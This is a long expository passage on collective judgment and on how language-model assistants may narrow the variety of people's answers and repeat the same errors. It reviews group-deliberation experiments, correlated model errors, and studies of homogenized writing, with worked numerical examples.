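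Among the 280 groups with complete data, the average of four groups' agreed answers had 49 percent less error than the average of 1,400 first answers. On questions that people had not discussed, a second attempt reduced the crowd's error by less than 3 percent, so extra thinking time doesn't explain the gain. But a single group's agreed answer was no better than the average of five people's first answers, and the advantage appeared only when the researchers combined several groups' answers.

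Discussion made people within each group more alike but made the groups differ more from one another. Averaging the final answers of five people from different groups gave a more accurate result than averaging all the first answers in the auditorium. Each group had reached an answer less biased than the average of its members' first answers, and much of the remaining error canceled out across groups because they had not heard one another. If a single assistant had taken part in all 280 discussions and given estimates that were too high in each, averaging across groups would not have removed its error.

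The way groups discussed a question also affected their accuracy. Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2025), in *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, repeated the experiment in text chatrooms with 125 groups of four and had trained raters score each conversation. Some groups merged their numbers, for example by dropping the extremes and averaging the rest. Others set their first guesses aside and broke the question into parts, for example by treating the Eiffel Tower as a building of 100 floors, each 3.5 meters high, to arrive at 350 meters. Groups that broke the question down made smaller errors, though the correlation was weak (−0.20). In a second experiment, groups told to break the question down were more accurate than groups told to combine their estimates. In a third, the method appeared to work better for groups than for people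 alone.

Of the four kinds of disagreement, these groups benefited from differences in facts and methods. For example, one member knows roughly how high a floor is, and another sees that floors are a sensible unit. When groups only combined their estimates, they reduced noise but learned little about why they disagreed.

In all of these experiments, people wrote down their own answers before they heard anyone else's. Economists have shown that a group can be less accurate when people hear earlier answers first. Suppose people announce in turn which of two options they think is right, and each person's own judgment is right 70 percent of the time. If the first two agree, the third does best to follow them even against her own judgment, because two opinions outweigh one, and everyone after her should do the same. If the first two disagree, the third is in the same position as the first. The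 first two agree on the right option 49 percent of the time and on the wrong one 9 percent of the time, so the line ends up right in 49 cases out of 58, or 84 percent, no matter how long it is. If 101 such people voted by secret ballot instead, the majority would almost never be wrong.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch called this an informational cascade in 1992. Many of the later people in the line hold a judgment that would have helped the group, but each has good reason to set it aside, so the others never learn of it. A committee whose members read an assistant's recommendation before forming their own views could fail in the same way.

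### Facts that only one member knows

In a hidden profile, the best option looks worse to every member because the facts in its favor are scattered among them. Stasser and Titus introduced the idea in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985) with an example in which three people must choose between A and B. Seven facts favor A and four favor B, all equally convincing.

| Member | Facts in favor of A | Facts in favor of B |
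|---|---|---|
| X | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b2, b3, b4 |
| Y | a1, a4, a5 | b1, b2, b3, b4 |
| Z | a1, a6, a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 |
| Whole group | seven | four |

Each of the three members knows three facts for A and four for B, so all three would vote for B before the discussion. If they pooled everything they knew, they would have seven facts for A and only four for B, and would see that A is the better choice.

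Stasser and Titus expected discussion to go wrong for two reasons. A fact that all three members know has three chances to come up, while a fact that only one member knows has one. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer. Suppose each member mentions each fact they know for B with probability 0.5 and each fact they know for A with probability 0.25. Each of B's facts comes up unless all three members omit it, so the probability that it comes up is 1 − 0.5³, or 0.875. For a1, which everyone knows, the probability is 1 − 0.75³, or 0.58, and for each of A's other six facts it is 0.25. On average, the group hears 3.5 facts for B and about 2.1 for A.

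The members already knew all the facts for B, though. A member who counted each fact only once would finish with four for B and, on average, four for A, because she would have learned one of the four she was missing. That is a tie, and a group that talked slightly more would favor A. Groups that stay with B therefore share too little and also give weight to hearing facts they already knew.

The experiment asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, and B and C had four each. In some groups, every member read everything. In others, each member read only two of A's good points but all of A's bad ones. The facts given to some of these groups made B look best to most members, while those given to others split members between B and C. Candidate A was chosen by 83 percent of the groups whose members had read everything,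 but by only about 18 percent of the groups whose members had each read part of the information.

Many later studies found the same. In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod published a meta-analysis of 65 of them, covering more than 3,000 groups. They reported that groups facing a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups that brought up a larger share of their unshared facts made better decisions, and meeting in person or online made no clear difference. How often groups find the best option varies with the task. In the hiring experiment of Córdova and colleagues, a third of the unassisted groups found the right candidate.

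Several obvious remedies have had disappointing results. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes paid groups for good decisions, but the groups still found the best candidate less often than they would have by guessing. According to the review in Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006), *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making*, it also didn't help to warn members that they held different facts, to hold them accountable for the decision, or to tell them to collect all the information before stating a preference. Groups did focus less on shared facts when there was less to remember or when members knew who was likely to hold which facts.

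It also helps if people believe the problem has a solution. Stasser and Stewart (1992), in *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, gave groups a murder mystery and told some that the evidence was enough to identify the culprit and others that it might not be. The groups that expected a definite answer paid more attention to clues that only one member had. Most committees can't use this approach, because nobody can promise them that their evidence is enough to settle the question.

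Even sharing every fact wouldn't solve the problem, because people who form a preference from partial facts tend to judge later facts by how well they fit it. In one comparison, almost half of groups would still have failed after exchanging everything. Writing down a view beforehand protects a person's judgment from the group's influence, but it can therefore also make that person slower to accept what the group knows.

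### Real dissenters and assigned ones

If early agreement ends the search for facts, groups that start out divided should do better. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested this in 2006 with 135 groups of three, which had to pick the best of four job candidates in a hidden profile. Groups whose members all favored the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups whose members favored different candidates succeeded more often, even when no member favored the right one, and more often still when one did. The divided groups discussed the candidates more intensively and in a somewhat more balanced way. Having one dissenter helped about as much as having all three members disagree.

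This is the clearest evidence that even a mistaken dissenter can help. When two people back different wrong candidates, they have to give reasons, and those reasons include facts that favor a third. But a split doesn't guarantee success. Stasser and Titus had also expected division to help, yet most of their groups that began split between B and C still failed to choose A.

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that dissent changes how other people think even when it fails to persuade them. In an experiment by Nemeth and Kwan (1987), people named the first three-letter word they noticed in a string of letters, then learned that either most of the others in their group or only one had read a word backward. Those who heard it was most of the others switched to reading backward and neglected the usual direction. Those who heard it was only one read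 forward, backward and in mixed order, and found more words. In Nemeth and Chiles (1988), a lone dissenter wrongly called blue slides green, but still showed the people present that they could disagree. When a whole group later called red slides orange, these people went along far less often than people who had never met a dissenter.

Most committees can't choose members who disagree, so researchers have tried assigning members to disagree. Greitemeyer and colleagues had each member of a three-person group argue for one of three options, regardless of their own view, and rotated the roles so that everyone argued for every option. These groups discussed more shared and more unshared facts than groups that talked freely. With practice, they brought up more unshared facts, but their decisions did not significantly improve. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made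 better decisions than groups that talked freely, but they also had more personal friction, which could make a decision harder to carry out. According to the paper, the benefit may shrink when the facts are more strongly stacked against the best option.

In a 2001 study by Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, people who faced a genuine dissenter produced more and better solutions than people who faced someone assigned to play devil's advocate, even when the advocate actually held the assigned view. In a related experiment, facing a devil's advocate led people to think of more support for the view they already held.

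One likely reason is that an assigned advocate would object to any plan, so the group can learn only from the reasons given, not from the objection itself. When someone who usually agrees objects sincerely, the others also learn that a competent person has considered the same question and reached a different conclusion. An assistant told to play devil's advocate has the same problem as an assigned advocate, though it may still help by raising an option that the group had skipped.

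### Settling too soon

Disagreement can also be useful because it keeps people working on different things. Kevin Zollman, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, studied this in 2007 and 2010 with a model of scientists choosing between two methods. They know how well the old method works but not the new one. In each round, they all use the method they believe is better and share their results with the scientists they are linked to. The new method is better, but if everyone comes to believe it is worse, nobody tries it again and no new evidence can correct the mistake. In Zollman's simulations, communities in which everyone saw everyone's results settled faster but chose the better method less often than communities with fewer links.

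A simplified example shows why. Suppose an old treatment cures half of all patients and a new one cures 60 percent. Three doctors each try the new treatment on ten patients and give it up if it cures fewer than half of the patients they know about. If they keep their results to themselves, each has a 17 percent chance of giving up, but the chance that all three do is only about 0.5 percent. If they pool their results, each doctor's chance of giving up falls to about 10 percent, but if one gives up, all three do. Sharing results therefore makes each doctor less likely to abandon the better treatment, but makes it about twenty times as likely that all three will abandon it.

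The same trade-off appeared in the calculations for a shared assistant, where advice that improved each person's answer could make a large group's average worse. Zollman's remedy is for the doctors to experiment separately for long enough that later results can correct an unlucky start, and then to share their results, since two of them may otherwise keep using the worse treatment. Stubbornness can have the same effect as keeping results private. In Zollman's 2010 paper, scientists who began with strong and differing convictions kept trying both methods even when everyone could see all the results. But if scientists are that stubborn and also see few of the others' results, they can disagree indefinitely, and the community never settles on the better method.

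It is unclear how common such cases are. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor showed in 2017 that Zollman's effect appears mainly when the problem is hard, meaning that the two methods differ little, the samples are small and there are few scientists. With more data or a larger difference, sharing everything does little harm and saves time. *Cultural selection shapes network structure* gives some experimental support for the general idea. In its laboratory study, dense networks at first helped groups with a complex problem, but the fast spread of successful solutions then made groups search less for others. Becker adds that two poor solutions, unlike two poor estimates, can't be averaged into a good one. A group that drops an idea it needed therefore can't make up for the loss with the ideas that remain.

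### Does diversity beat ability?

Lu Hong and Scott Page argued in 2004 that a random group of problem solvers can outperform a group of the best ones because its members are more diverse. In their simulation, solvers search for a high value among 2,000 positions on a ring, each with a random value. Each solver has three step sizes between 1 and 12. A solver with steps 2, 5 and 9 who stands at position 100 checks positions 102, 105 and 109 in order, moves to the first one with a higher value, and repeats this until no step leads higher. The next member of the group continues from there, and the group finishes when nobody can improve. Ten randomly chosen solvers beat the ten best individuals by about two points on a scale of 100. The best individuals tended to have similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places.

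Hong and Page also proved that a large enough group drawn at random from a large enough population almost surely beats an equally large group of that population's best individuals. The theorem assumes that no solver always finds the best answer alone, but that wherever a group is stuck, some solver in the population can improve on its answer. The random group wins because, as the population grows, the group of the best fills up with copies of the single best solver, which can't improve on one another's answers.

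Abigail Thompson, a mathematician at the University of California, Davis, criticized this work in 2014. Thompson pointed out errors in the published theorem and argued that the repaired version is trivial, since a group in which someone can always improve on a wrong answer will reach the right one, while copies of one imperfect solver will not. Thompson also argued that the simulation shows the benefit of randomness, which computer scientists have long used to keep search programs from getting stuck, and has no bearing on diversity among people.

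Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that the random groups succeed because random selection tends to give them a wider range of steps, which is diversity in the sense Hong and Page meant. This seems right about the simulation, but it doesn't answer Thompson's complaint that the theorem gets its conclusion by assuming someone can always improve a wrong answer. In a real committee, there may be no such person. The others would also have to recognize the improvement, and the failures with hidden profiles show that they often don't.

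In the original ring, neighboring positions have unrelated values, so a solver who does well on one ring has no particular advantage on the next. Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues made the values vary more smoothly. Skill then carried over from one problem to another, and the best individuals could outperform the random group. Diversity therefore helps most when past success is a poor predictor of success on the next problem.

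Experiments with language models offer a partial test of whether a group of copies benefits from deliberation. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026), three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google discussed how many disks were in a jar and whether a conference should accept a paper. Their agreed answers were more accurate than the average of their separate ones. Groups of three copies of one model gained nothing from the same procedure. The three models were of similar ability, so the comparison doesn't show whether a mixed group would also beat copies of a much stronger model.

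## How alike the answers and errors of language models are

The argument's second premise is that people who use one assistant get similar content and that this content contains the same errors. These two claims need separate evidence, because identical answers can be correct and do a group no harm, while two reports that share no sentences can rest on the same false figure. Giving each member a different company's model would restore independence only if the models make mistakes on different questions.

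### Fifty answers to one request

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known measurement of how similar language models' answers are. The researchers picked 100 requests that people had typed to a chatbot and that had no single right answer, such as one for a motto for a self-help page. They sent each request to every model fifty times, with settings that allowed a lot of randomness, and reported on 25 models in detail. To compare the answers, they turned each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The similarity score for two embeddings is near 0 if the texts are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

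When one model answered a request fifty times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Randomly paired answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from two different models to the same request were nearly as similar as those from one model, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba produced the same motto, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

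Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that random pairs are too easy a comparison, because any two answers to one request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. Using Jiang and colleagues' data, they found a median similarity of about 0.7 between answers that express different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs scored above 0.8, compared with at least 61 percent of all pairs of answers from one model to one request. So the models do repeat their ideas, but much less than the gap between 0.8 and 0.1 suggests. Jiang and colleagues now write that the random pairs only indicate the scale.

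Direct counts of ideas are easier to interpret. Schaeffer and colleagues asked fifteen newer models for metaphors about time and had another model label what each of the 750 answers compared time to. About 81 percent mentioned a river. If three people each asked a randomly chosen model from this group, all three would get a river about half the time. But time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. Across topics, asking for something unexpected lowered the share of the most common idea from 48 percent to about 35 percent.

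People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team has human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but suspected that language models had written most of them. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett compared models with people on creative tasks in 2025 and found that models' responses resembled one another much more than people's did.

### Why preference tuning narrows answers

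Preference tuning can nearly eliminate an answer that 40 percent of raters prefer, as the calculation with answers X and Y showed. It can also reduce the variety of answers when nobody has a considered preference. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarizes work by Zhang and colleagues, who report that raters tend to favor text to which the untuned model assigned a higher probability, even when two answers are equally correct. Researchers call this typicality bias.

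A small bias is enough. Say the untuned model gives X 60 percent of the time and Y 40 percent, and the two are equally good, but raters choose X 55 percent of the time because it sounds more familiar. With the penalty β at 0.1, the best-scoring model's odds of X over Y are

(60/40) × (55/45)¹⁰ ≈ 11

and Y falls from 40 percent of answers to about 8 percent. Hiring more raters wouldn't help, because it would only measure the 55 percent more precisely.

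Reward models can add arbitrary preferences. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of several hundred answers. The reward models' scores tracked the average human rating less well when people found answers about equally good or disagreed about them. If a reward model scores one of two equally popular answers higher, tuning will favor that answer even though people don't prefer it.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a study in which Liu looked for the stage of training where variety disappears. Training on examples of good replies preserved variety, but preference tuning reduced it. After preference tuning, 40 to 79 percent of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, got answers that all meant the same thing, though some of that agreement is welcome because the questions have correct answers. The choice of training examples also matters.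 Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's tendency to write about lighthouses and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in the data its developers used after the initial training.

The effect is strongest when the request calls for variety. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models that had to pick among equally likely options gave the same one in more than 94 percent of calls. If five colleagues each asked such a model to choose one of four restaurants at random, most or all of them would probably get the same restaurant. Models don't always narrow the range of answers, though. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models, on some datasets, gave more varied answers than the texts they were supposed to match.

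### How many different claims people get

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured how varied language models' factual claims are. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, using the same 200 wordings for each topic. They then broke the 1.7 million answers into about 70 million claims and grouped the claims that meant the same thing.

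Their score is an effective number of claims, calculated as the exponential of −Σ p ln p, where p is each distinct claim's share of all mentions. A hundred claims that come up equally often score 100. If one of them gets half of all mentions and the other 99 split the rest evenly, the score drops to about 20.

The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reports that newer versions made more varied claims than older ones in every model family except Alibaba's Qwen. This counts against the view that models are steadily narrowing what people read. OpenAI's GPT-5, the newest model in the study, had the highest variety score of any model, 2,621. The first forty Google results for each topic scored 3,110, and the true figure is probably higher, because the researchers had fewer claims from search to work with. The paper puts GPT-5 at least 18.7 percent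 below Google, but that is how much higher Google's score was. GPT-5's score was 15.7 percent lower.

Models made more varied claims when given passages retrieved from the web. A typical model's score for variety was about 940 from memory and about 1,600 with the passages. Larger models scored lower than smaller ones, possibly because they memorize more and so repeat the same facts. On topics tied to a particular country, the models' claims, which were all in English, matched English Wikipedia more closely than the local-language edition for five of eight countries. The local-language edition was not clearly the closer match for any of the eight.

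These scores describe what many users receive collectively, but one person normally reads one answer, and few people read forty web pages before a meeting. A rare claim may also be false or irrelevant, since the scores don't measure accuracy. The study therefore supports the premise that models' answers are similar in content, but it doesn't show how many facts a committee would lose by asking a model instead of searching the web.

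### When models choose the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly. On 14,042 four-option questions, pairs drawn from 71 models did so 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Among 349 models, on questions that mostly had ten options, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent expected by chance.

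Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. A committee that gives each member one of the best available models may therefore get less variety than one would expect from the different brands.

Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because wrong options are rarely equally tempting. If one attracts 75 percent of the people who get a question wrong and the others attract 15 and 10 percent, two people who err independently will choose the same one 59.5 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues found almost the same rate, 60 percent, among models. Their result shows that a second model often repeats the first one's mistake, whatever the reason, but they had no human answers to these questions, so it doesn't show that models share more errors than human colleagues do.

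The figure was even higher in a more recent test, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. The best model answered 90.5 percent of the questions correctly, but a majority vote of fifteen models got only 84.3 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, so the vote overrode a correct model on about 14 percent of the questions. A committee that settled questions by polling several assistants would lose useful dissent among them in the same way.

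When many decision-makers rely on one system, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with planting a single crop everywhere. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms hire in turn from the same applicants. If both use one algorithm's ranking, the second firm never gets its first choice, though it often would with a separate ranking. This is why firms can hire worse overall when they share an algorithm, even if it is slightly better than their separate rankings.

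Kim and colleagues simulated a related harm to applicants. Up to twenty firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With twenty firms, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms' rankings had been random and unrelated, the figure would have been 0.3 percent (0.75²⁰). Some of the excluded applicants were presumably poor candidates whom independent evaluators would also have rejected. This harm arises when every department consults the same assistant and rejects the same applicant, so one hiring committee can't cause it alone.

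### What a correlation of 0.77 means

Spiro compared the probabilities that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave for 568 questions from Metaculus. Such forecasts allow finer measurement of error than right and wrong answers do. The error is the stated probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so by the formula for the effective number of judges, the three are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people and concludes that the models act as a single oracle.

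However, errors measured this way correlate even between forecasters who share no mistake. Suppose two people know nothing about the questions and always say 50 percent. Both are 50 points too low whenever the event happens and 50 points too high whenever it doesn't, so their errors have a correlation of 1.

Better forecasters show the same effect in a weaker form. Let half of the events happen, and let two forecasters say 65 percent on average for those that do and 35 percent for those that don't. Around these averages, their forecasts vary independently, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The variance their errors share is 0.35², or 0.1225, and each forecaster's own scatter adds 0.2², or 0.04. The correlation is therefore

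0.1225 / (0.1225 + 0.04) = 0.75

and each forecaster's Brier score is about 0.16, the same as the best model's in Spiro's study. Nearly all of the 0.77 could thus come from how hard the events were to predict.

This doesn't show that the models were independent. To test that, Spiro could correlate their errors separately for events that happened and events that didn't. For the two imaginary forecasters, both correlations would be zero. The human figures also come from earlier research, so a fair comparison needs individual people's forecasts on the same 568 questions. Averaging the three models' forecasts would still gain little, but the same might be true of averaging three people's.

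Spiro's second study tested whether human forecasters had absorbed the models' errors. It used 179 questions open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved toward the models' later answers (a correlation of 0.20), but both also tended toward the actual outcomes. After Spiro controlled for the outcome, a 10-point gap between the crowd and the models was associated with only about 0.2 points of extra movement toward the models, which is indistinguishable from zero.

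The study had 23 percent power, so it would have missed an effect of this size about three times in four. It also used the crowd's first forecast after February 1, 2023, about two months after the launch, when few forecasters can have relied much on the new tool. The models it used for comparison were newer than the one those forecasters could have consulted. The study therefore provides very little evidence about people who use an assistant every day.

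The third study compared the topics on which people and models were too confident that events would happen. Before ChatGPT's launch, the two patterns had a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. Afterward it was −0.28, but the later period had only 60 questions. The change was not statistically significant and may well be due to chance. On technology, people and models both overestimated by 25 points before the launch. People underestimated by 8 points afterward, but on only eight questions.

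### People and models on the same questions

Abels and Lenaerts make the like-for-like comparison that the forecasting study lacks. People and 18 models judged whether news headlines were genuine or altered by swapping one group for another, such as women for men. For each pair of judges, the researchers calculated a statistic called Q, which is 0 if the two judges' successes are unrelated and 1 if they never fail separately. Q averaged 0.855 between models, 0.387 between people and 0.548 in mixed groups.

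The models' Q of 0.855 means that the odds that one judge is right are about 13 times as high when the other is right as when the other is wrong. For people, with a Q of 0.387, they are only 2.3 times as high. This is good evidence that a group of models shares more errors than a group of people, at least for models from 2025 and earlier. But some of the difference may be noise, because the average person was right 55 percent of the time, and people who are close to guessing make scattered errors even when they all know the same things.

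A newer study, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026), had fifteen small open models estimate unfamiliar quantities. Across questions, errors correlated at 0.91 between two answers from the same model and at 0.59 between answers from different models. Thirty answers are therefore worth about 1.1 independent ones if they come from one model and 1.65 if from different models. Every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but this explained only a minor part of the shared error. The study had no human participants, and it can't separate the effect of similar training text from that of the questions themselves.

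### When different models help

In Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6 percent compared with teams that each used a single model. But none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried was significantly better than a team of copies of the best model. Three rounds of debate among copies of a model reduced the spread of their answers by 93 percent but left their shared error almost unchanged.

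Discussion worked better in experiments by Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues, where it helped three different models but not copies of one model. The three models also discussed 44 World Cup questions before the matches took place. Their agreed forecasts were more accurate than the average of their separate forecasts, and statistically indistinguishable from betting market prices.

Even so, the best single model beat the mixed group at counting disks, reviewing papers and forecasting football. Google's model was best at disks and football and Anthropic's at papers, which nobody could have known in advance. On another task, Google's model was the least accurate of the three. A mixture therefore protects a group that doesn't know which model to trust from relying on a poor one, but a group that does know would do better to use that model alone.

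Adding people can help more than adding models, but the result depends on how the group combines the answers. The table shows the accuracy of groups of eight in Abels and Lenaerts's experiment, using a plain average and using weights fitted separately to each kind of headline.

| Group of eight | Plain average | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| People | 61.1% | 74.9% |
| Randomly chosen models | 65.2% | 70.1% |
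| Models with high test scores | 65.4% | 75.2% |
| People and randomly chosen models | 64.1% | 77.7% |
| People and models with high test scores | 67.8% | 81.3% |

GPT-4o alone was right 72.1 percent of the time, more often than any plain average. The mixed groups outperformed it only with fitted weights, which gave more influence to members who had done well on similar headlines. To fit these weights, a group needs a record of past answers that it can check, which a platform that screens thousands of headlines could have but a committee that hires twice a year could not.

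Combining different models may be more useful for revealing doubt than for raising accuracy. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models chosen to differ from one another with less diverse groups of equal ability. Votes by the more diverse groups produced fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, though usually only about one fewer per hundred questions. On the hardest benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers and 1.2 fewer right answers per hundred questions, and left 5.5 more unanswered. An unanswered question is often better for a committee than a wrong answer, because it gives members a reason to keep looking.

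Shared errors also weaken this warning. If two models are each right 80 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions and err independently, they disagree on 32 percent of questions, and when they agree they are right 94 percent of the time. With an error correlation of 0.6, they disagree on only 13 percent, and they are right 84 percent of the time when they agree, only slightly better than one model alone. Sasahara and colleagues cite measurements in which pairs of leading models disagreed on 16 to 38 percent of multiple-choice questions, so a group using two models will often have something to discuss. But members who consult their models in private will notice the disagreement only if they compare answers before settling on one.

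## Whether people who write with an assistant produce more similar work

The argument's third premise is that when a model gives everyone similar answers, people carry much of that content into what they write and believe, rather than rewriting or ignoring it. To test the part about writing, researchers have some people work with an assistant and others work alone, then compare how similar the texts are within each group. Collective diversity is the average dissimilarity between different people's texts, so it falls as homogenization increases. Because it describes the collection as a whole, it can fall even if every writer produces something better than they would have alone.

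### How researchers compare texts

Most of these studies turn each text into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and score each pair of texts by cosine similarity. To calculate it, you multiply the two lists number by number, add up the products and divide by the length of each list (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers).

| Proposal to the city council | Embedding |
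|---|---|
| Close Main Street to cars | (4, 3) |
| Keep Main Street open to cars | (3, 4) |
| Build a swimming pool | (−3, 4) |

Each list has a length of 5. The similarity of the first two proposals is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4)/25 = 0.96, that of the first and third is 0, and that of the second and third is 0.28. The average is 0.41, so the collective diversity is 1 − 0.41 = 0.59.

The first two proposals count as nearly identical because they share a topic and most of their words, but the council can't adopt both. People can write similar texts and still disagree, so a drop in collective diversity doesn't mean that they have come to agree.

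The diversity score can also rise without any important change. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, had a language model revise its own stories twice. Measured diversity rose slightly, but the revisions mostly changed the wording rather than the plots. Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, compared the personal statements of 372,793 college applicants before and after ChatGPT's release. The later essays used more varied words but expressed less varied ideas, so measuring vocabulary alone would have led to the wrong conclusion.

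Asking people to sort texts by idea avoids some of these problems. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) asked three people to sort batches of 20 one-sentence hypotheses, grouping those that meant the same thing. On average, they found 7.5 different hypotheses among 20 from people working alone and 1.8 among 20 taken directly from one model. Across ten batches, the researchers' embedding measure had a correlation of 0.98 with these counts. This supports using the measure for short hypotheses, but it doesn't show that the measure distinguishes arguments for a proposal from arguments against it.

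### A small average effect

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) provides the best overall estimate, combining 61 effect sizes from 19 studies that compared people using generative AI with people working without it. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of d = 0.334, where d is the difference between the two groups' average similarity divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, about 63 percent of the assisted texts are more similar to their group than the average unaided text is to its own, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

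By the usual conventions this is a small effect, and publication bias doesn't seem to explain it. An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), found a much larger one. It estimated that assistance lowered the diversity of ideas by 0.86 standard deviations, but it included only six comparisons, and the confidence interval ran from 0.40 to 1.33. The newer figure deserves more weight, but neither can be converted into a number of lost ideas, because a standard deviation means something different on each study's scale.

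The effect also varied by task. Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that it was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transportation, and weaker in very open exercises, such as listing unusual uses for a paperclip. Most committees work on defined problems, so the average across tasks may understate the effect on what their members write.

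Some of the studies gave people new tasks after they had stopped using the assistant, and their work still tended to be more alike. If this finding holds, a committee couldn't fully restore its variety by banning the assistant from the meeting after everyone had prepared with it. But only a few studies tested this, and de Rooij and Biskjaer call the evidence preliminary. They also found a small loss of diversity outside the laboratory, based on a few studies that compared essays and artworks from before and after the tools became common.

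In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023), people wrote essays alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. The essays' key points, compared by shared sequences of words, had an average similarity of 0.154 when people wrote alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the increase with InstructGPT was statistically significant, although both models contributed about the same amount of text. This fits the evidence that tuning on human feedback narrows a model's own answers.

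Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, offered some writers story ideas from a language model. Readers found the resulting stories more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writer was less creative. But the stories were more alike. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer gains from the help but the overall range of stories narrows.

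### How diversity changes as more people use one assistant

These experiments compare a group in which everyone has help with one in which nobody does. In practice, some members of a group will use the assistant and others won't. Nguyen and colleagues studied such mixed groups using eight creative tasks. In four, people proposed a scientific hypothesis, for example to explain why the stars are disappearing from the night sky one by one. In the other four, they wrote a story of three to five sentences around three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". About 450 people wrote hypotheses and 1,800 wrote stories, and the researchers collected around fifty answers for each task in each of eleven settings.

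The settings differed in who came up with the ideas, who wrote the draft and who finished it. They ranged from people doing everything to the assistant doing everything, and the researchers treated the assistant's answers in that last setting as those of people who simply copy. In the other settings, people edited the assistant's draft, gave it their own draft to finish, gave it ideas to write up, or wrote their own answer from its ideas.

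To find the diversity of a mixed population, imagine picking two people at random when a share x of them use the assistant. The chance that both work alone is (1 − x)², the chance that both use it is x², and the chance of one of each is 2x(1 − x). The average dissimilarity is therefore

D(x) = (1 − x)²H + x²A + 2x(1 − x)B

where H is the diversity of unaided work, A is the diversity of assisted work, and B is the average dissimilarity between an unaided text and an assisted one.

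If H and B are 0.6 and A is 0.4, the formula for diversity simplifies to 0.6 − 0.2x², where x is the share of the population using the assistant. Diversity falls from 0.6 to 0.55 when half the population uses the assistant, and to 0.4 when everyone does. The first tenth of the population to adopt it lowers diversity by only 0.002, while the last tenth lowers it by 0.038. An organization that tests an assistant on a few employees could easily miss the loss.

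A few users can even add variety if assisted texts differ more from unaided texts than unaided texts differ from one another (B > H). The first user adds something the others would not have written, but later users mostly add text similar to the first user's. If B is 0.7 and the other values stay the same, diversity rises to 0.625 when a quarter of the population uses the assistant, falls back to 0.6 when half do, and drops to 0.4 when everyone does. In a committee of five, one or two users would raise the average dissimilarity between members from 0.60 to 0.64, while five would lower it to 0.40.

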